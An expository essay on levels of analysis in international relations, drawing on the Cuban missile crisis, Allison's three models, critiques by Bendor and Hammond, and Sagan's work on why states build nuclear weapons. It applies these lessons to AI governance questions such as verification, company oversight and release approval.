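The lists that Neustadt and May recommend help someone compare a past case with the present, but not decide whose behaviour explains the past case. That choice can matter a great deal. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers took this as an escalation by the Soviet government, and some of them wanted to bomb the site that had fired. But Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order without Moscow's permission. Because Kennedy waited, he avoided punishing Moscow for an attack it had not authorised.

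### Singer's argument

The political scientist J. David Singer thought that scholars switched between levels of analysis too casually. In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (1961), he compared levels to map projections, which all distort something but are each accurate enough for some purposes.

Singer discussed two levels, the whole system of states and the single state. Researchers who study the system can see broad patterns, such as how alliances form and break up, but they tend to treat all states as alike and to assume that states have little freedom of choice. Researchers who study a single state can trace how its government reached a decision, and so can find causes where a study of the system would show only correlations. This takes much more work and tempts researchers to exaggerate differences between countries. Singer complained that American textbooks tended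 to credit virtues to the United States and vices to its adversaries.

He thought the two levels were equally promising for prediction, which he considered easier than explanation. Most people can predict that a car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator without being able to explain why.

Singer also argued that findings from different levels do not simply add up. Consider two of his examples:

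- When the two most powerful states are in conflict, the other states tend to divide into two camps.
- A powerful state in conflict with an equal tends to press its weaker neighbours to join its side.

These are different findings, because the first could be true without the second if weak states chose a side out of their own fear. To combine them, a researcher has to show that the pressure causes the neighbours to join. Singer called this step a "prior translation" from one level to the other.

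The same problem arises between a state and the organisations inside it. LibreTexts' *Levels of Analysis and the Changing Ambitions of a Discipline* adds that being clear about the level of analysis guards against cherry-picking. For example, the contrast between a muddled Washington and a single-minded Stalin in 1946 may come partly from studying government departments in the United States but the leader in the Soviet Union.

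### Allison's three models

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American spy plane photographed them on 14 October. Kennedy consulted a committee of advisers, known as the ExCom, and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explains the crisis in three ways and uses chess to show how they differ. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will probably assume that one player is trying to win, as in the rational-state model. But several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by routine, as in the routines model, or several players with different aims might share control of the pieces and bargain over each move, as in the bargaining model.

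The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, then built the launch sites without camouflage, where a spy plane could photograph them. An analyst using the rational-state model looks for a purpose. Perhaps Khrushchev wanted Washington to see the missiles, or expected them to be ready before anyone saw them. Under the routines model, the likely reason is habit. Crews built the sites as they did at home, without camouflage, and the same habit exposed the air-defence sites. An analyst using the bargaining model asks who advised Khrushchev and what they stood to gain. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba that spring and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Khrushchev already wanted to send them, so he welcomed the news.

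Each explanation suggests a different way for an analyst to interpret unusual building work at a rival's data centre. The work may be a signal or a calculated risk, the builder may always work that way, or the rival's leader may wrongly believe that nobody can see it.

Different levels of analysis give different reasons why the Americans found the missiles so late. No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. A rational state might accept this gap, since China had just shot down a U-2 and losing another could have forced Washington to stop the flights. Allison put more weight on routines and rivalry. Officials decided on 4 October to photograph western Cuba, but the flight took place ten days later, after the air force and the CIA had argued over whose pilot should fly it. A bargaining explanation adds that officials who had publicly denied that Cuba had offensive missiles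 had little desire to find them before the November elections.

Kennedy blockaded Cuba rather than bomb the missiles there. The blockade showed resolve and left Khrushchev room to retreat, which is reason enough for a rational state. But most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, had at first liked the idea of a small, precise air strike. The air force told him it could not guarantee to destroy every missile. According to Allison, its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and therefore called for very heavy bombing. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling a missile would take six days. In the bargaining model, the more important fact is that the advisers closest to Kennedy, including his brother Robert, came to oppose the strike.

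### Critics and new evidence

Allison's comparison was not entirely fair to the rational-state model. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that Allison's rational state has no uncertainty about its rival and ignores how the rival will respond to its moves. They sketch a game in which the United States chooses whether to inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. Close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none. Casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none.

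The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if nobody is looking closely, and the United States wants to look closely only if there is something to find. Neither side can therefore settle on one choice without giving the other a reason to change, so each has to keep the other guessing. Let *q* be the probability that the Soviet Union installs missiles. The United States is indifferent between the two kinds of inspection when

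*q* − (1 − *q*) = −*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* = 3/5.

The Soviet Union would install missiles 60 per cent of the time, and the United States would sometimes fail to look closely even though everyone was rational. A missed missile site is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bureaucratic failure.

Bendor and Hammond also question two assumptions in the routines model. One is that simple rules produce predictable behaviour. Suppose an organisation sets each year's figure by multiplying last year's figure, *x*, by 3.7(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, it gets 0.888, then 0.368, then 0.861, and the figures never settle. Although the rule stays the same, each year's figure can be far from the last, contrary to Allison's view that what an organisation does today is the best guide to what it will do tomorrow.

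The other assumption, that an organisation is as limited as its members, is not always true. The US Navy had several teams work separately on a key part of its Polaris missile. If five independent teams each have a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. Someone who uses organisations only to explain blunders will miss how they can make success more likely.

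Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would need to bargain with people he can dismiss. They quote Stephen Krasner, who argued in 1972 that a president chooses the heads of the main departments, mostly people who share his values, and can make them produce options on any issue he cares about. Krasner also thought the bargaining model gave leaders an excuse, since voters cannot blame a president for a policy that nobody chose. Kennedy's advisers may have disagreed about what would work rather than about what they wanted, and by Allison's own account everyone knew that Kennedy would decide.

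Later evidence mostly supports Krasner on this point. Recordings of the ExCom show Kennedy arguing on 27 October that trading American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba would look reasonable to most people, while many of his advisers objected. That evening, with only a few of the advisers aware of it, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles from Turkey. The trade also weakens a popular lesson about states, that American firmness and military superiority were enough to make Khrushchev back down.

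Other records change the answers to the three puzzles. Soviet planners meant to hide the missiles among the palms, but the trees were too sparse to conceal them, so bad advice explains more than either routine or a wish for discovery. Bad weather accounts for about half of the ten-day delay before the U-2 flight. The air force was right to doubt that it could destroy every missile, regardless of how it classified them, because American photographs had revealed only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union took home.

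The routines model still explains some of the crisis well. Kennedy's advisers did not know that the submarines the navy was chasing carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice charges to force one submarine to the surface. The navy was following a procedure for signalling to submarines, but the Soviet crew thought they might be under attack.

### Why states build nuclear weapons

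The choice of level affects policy more directly when the question is why states want nuclear weapons. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) compares explanations based on foreign threats, domestic interests and norms (shared beliefs about what a respectable modern state does).

Sagan argues that fear of China, the usual explanation for India's 1974 nuclear test, was not decisive. China had defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, but India neither started a crash programme nor tried consistently to get a promise of protection from a nuclear power, as he would expect if that fear had been decisive. Prime Minister Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of the cost. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Bhabha's successor opposed nuclear explosions and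 stopped the preparations for one.

After he died in 1971, scientists who favoured a test lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. She reportedly told her defence minister about it only ten days beforehand. The test took place during a recession and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third within a month. Sagan admits that nobody has firm evidence of why she agreed, but the secrecy towards the defence ministry makes it less likely that military need was the main reason.

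France is Sagan's main example of a state that built the bomb for status. French governments approved secret weapons research in December 1954 and paid for a prototype in 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, which many historians use to explain the French bomb. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced a similar Soviet threat and never built a bomb.

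Each explanation implies a different policy for an outside government such as the United States:

| Why a state wants the bomb | Policy that follows | Case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| It fears an enemy | Promise to defend allies, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first | Pakistan |
| Scientists, officers or politicians benefit | Publicise the true costs, make loans depend on lower military spending, and offer weapons scientists other work | India |
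| The bomb brings prestige | Stop threatening to use nuclear weapons first, and offer other kinds of status | France |

Some of these policies work against each other. A promise to use nuclear weapons first may reassure an ally, but it also suggests to everyone else that great powers need them.

Sagan accepts that foreign threats explain the largest number of cases, and concludes that different states had different reasons. The student essay *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* argues that a state builds and keeps the bomb only if all three motives are present. If so, removing any one motive would be enough to stop a state from building or keeping the bomb, and governments could avoid the policies that conflict with each other. But the essay covers only four countries, and a determined researcher could probably find some trace of each motive in any large government.

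### A strong claim and a weak one

Allison compared models to fishing nets, whose mesh and position determine what an analyst catches. The comparison could mean that the level determines the answer, so that people who study states will always conclude that states were responsible, or only that the level determines which evidence people collect.

The choice of level does not always decide which causes are found, because evidence can overturn an explanation at the level where it was proposed. The dates of the French nuclear decisions count against Suez as the original cause at any level of analysis. Similarly, a historian of organisations cannot blame the late U-2 flight entirely on a quarrel between the air force and the CIA, because weather reports show that bad weather also delayed it.

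But the choice of level can decide which causes a researcher finds if the researcher stops looking too soon. Sagan complains that scholars often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. Most states have some enemy, so these scholars nearly always find a threat.

Good evidence supports the weak claim. In a review that Bendor and Hammond quote, Harrison Wagner credited Allison with finding information that "no one else had thought to look for". Someone who compared only American and Soviet strength would have had no reason to ask what the air force meant by "mobile".

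Some explanations at different levels also seem to disagree only because they explain different things. Rivalry between two states may be why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, while an adviser's mistake is why the Americans saw them. The same distinction applies to AI, where a negotiator may want to know whether a rival will build dangerous AI and an inspector may want to know whether anyone would notice.

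### Organisational steps inside a state-level mechanism

An explanation at one level often depends on an explanation at another. In the two-state game with inspectors, *d* was the chance that a state discovers its rival's secret programme in time to catch up. That chance describes a state, but it depends on whether people collect the evidence and pass it on, and whether leaders believe it.

An agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on 12 September 1962. The report reached CIA headquarters on 21 September, two days after American intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send such missiles. Intelligence collection had worked, but the report arrived too late for their estimate.

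If each of these three steps works 80 per cent of the time once the previous one has worked, *d* is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. By the formula for that game, a state will then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 65 per cent likely to do the same. If each step works only 65 per cent of the time, *d* falls to about 27 per cent, below the one-third needed for any agreement to hold, so the state will race however much it trusts its rival.

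This is the kind of translation that Singer asked for. It shows that someone studying states can safely ignore organisations when the steps inside the state work reliably enough that the result would be the same. Nobody knows yet how reliable those steps are for AI. An intelligence agency might photograph a rival's data centre and still fail to convince a minister that the training run inside it was dangerous.

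### What a frontier AI company corresponds to

Comparisons between nuclear history and AI raise a further problem, because the actors do not match neatly. A frontier AI company resembles several actors from nuclear history:

| Possible match | What they have in common | Lesson | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state | It fears that a competitor will overtake it | Find ways to verify promises between companies | A government can fine or close a company |
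| A weapons laboratory | Its staff know the technology best and gain from more of it | Governments need experts who do not depend on it | A weapons laboratory does not sell its product to the public |
| A military contractor | It can do work that the state pays for | Put safety terms in the contract | It may have millions of other customers |
| A power plant operator | An accident could hurt outsiders | Require reports of near-misses | It replaces its product far more often than a plant replaces a reactor |

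One company can fit all four descriptions, so there is little use in asking which of them it "really" is. But the descriptions can lead to conflicting lessons. If AI companies are like rival states, they will hide safety problems when disclosure might help a competitor, whereas if they share a reputation, as the American power companies did after Three Mile Island, they will want to hear about each other's problems.

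Evidence can help resolve this disagreement. Researchers could check whether an accident at one company makes customers and regulators lose confidence in every company, or whether customers just move to a competitor. If customers just move, a reporting scheme modelled on the nuclear industry's would probably need legal force.

People may be most likely to overlook the parallel between weapons laboratories and AI companies, since AI companies are private. In India, Bhabha had expert knowledge and an interest in the outcome, and his estimate left out much of the cost. A government that relies on AI companies to tell it how close a rival is, or what a national AI project would cost, is in much the same position as Shastri was with Bhabha.

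### One person's decision

Individuals can also be compared. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons reports that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person holding that power, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The obvious lesson for AI is to require a second person's consent before a company releases a dangerous model.

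That lesson depends on how much the head of a company decides alone. The president has sole authority over nuclear launches so that one person can act within minutes. A company usually has weeks or months to test a model, and its head answers to a board. Formal power can also differ from actual power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Requiring a second signature would have added little protection if the second signer would have been forced out for refusing.

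A second person may also make the same mistake as the first, since both would rely on the same test results and the harm from a model depends on what its users do. Requiring the second person's consent would help most against haste or ambition. Letting outsiders test the model first would help more against ignorance.

### Starting from the decision

One way to choose a level of analysis is to start from a decision someone has to make now and ask who can make it. The most useful nuclear cases are then those in which someone with similar powers faced a similar choice.

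A trade minister deciding whether to restrict chip exports wants to know how another state will respond, so uranium controls and the bargaining over the NPT are a sensible place to start. A regulator writing rules on accident reports needs to know what employees do after a mistake, so the record of power plants and air bases is more useful. A company board deciding who may approve a release can learn more from the arguments over launch authority than from arms control treaties.

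After choosing a level, the decision-maker should look one level down for any step that could fail. A minister, for instance, should ask whether customs officers can recognise a restricted chip. Looking one level up is also worthwhile, because competition between companies may undermine a reporting rule that would work well within a single company.

The main danger in this approach is that people will study only the causes they can control, or prefer to control. A board may prefer examining its procedures to asking whether its chief executive has too much power. Causes beyond a decision-maker's control still matter, because knowing about them can help the decision-maker see that a policy is unlikely to work. The United States could not choose India's prime minister or run its atomic energy commission. But if Sagan is right about India's 1974 nuclear test, an American promise to protect India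 from China would probably not have prevented it, and American officials would have benefited from knowing that before offering one.
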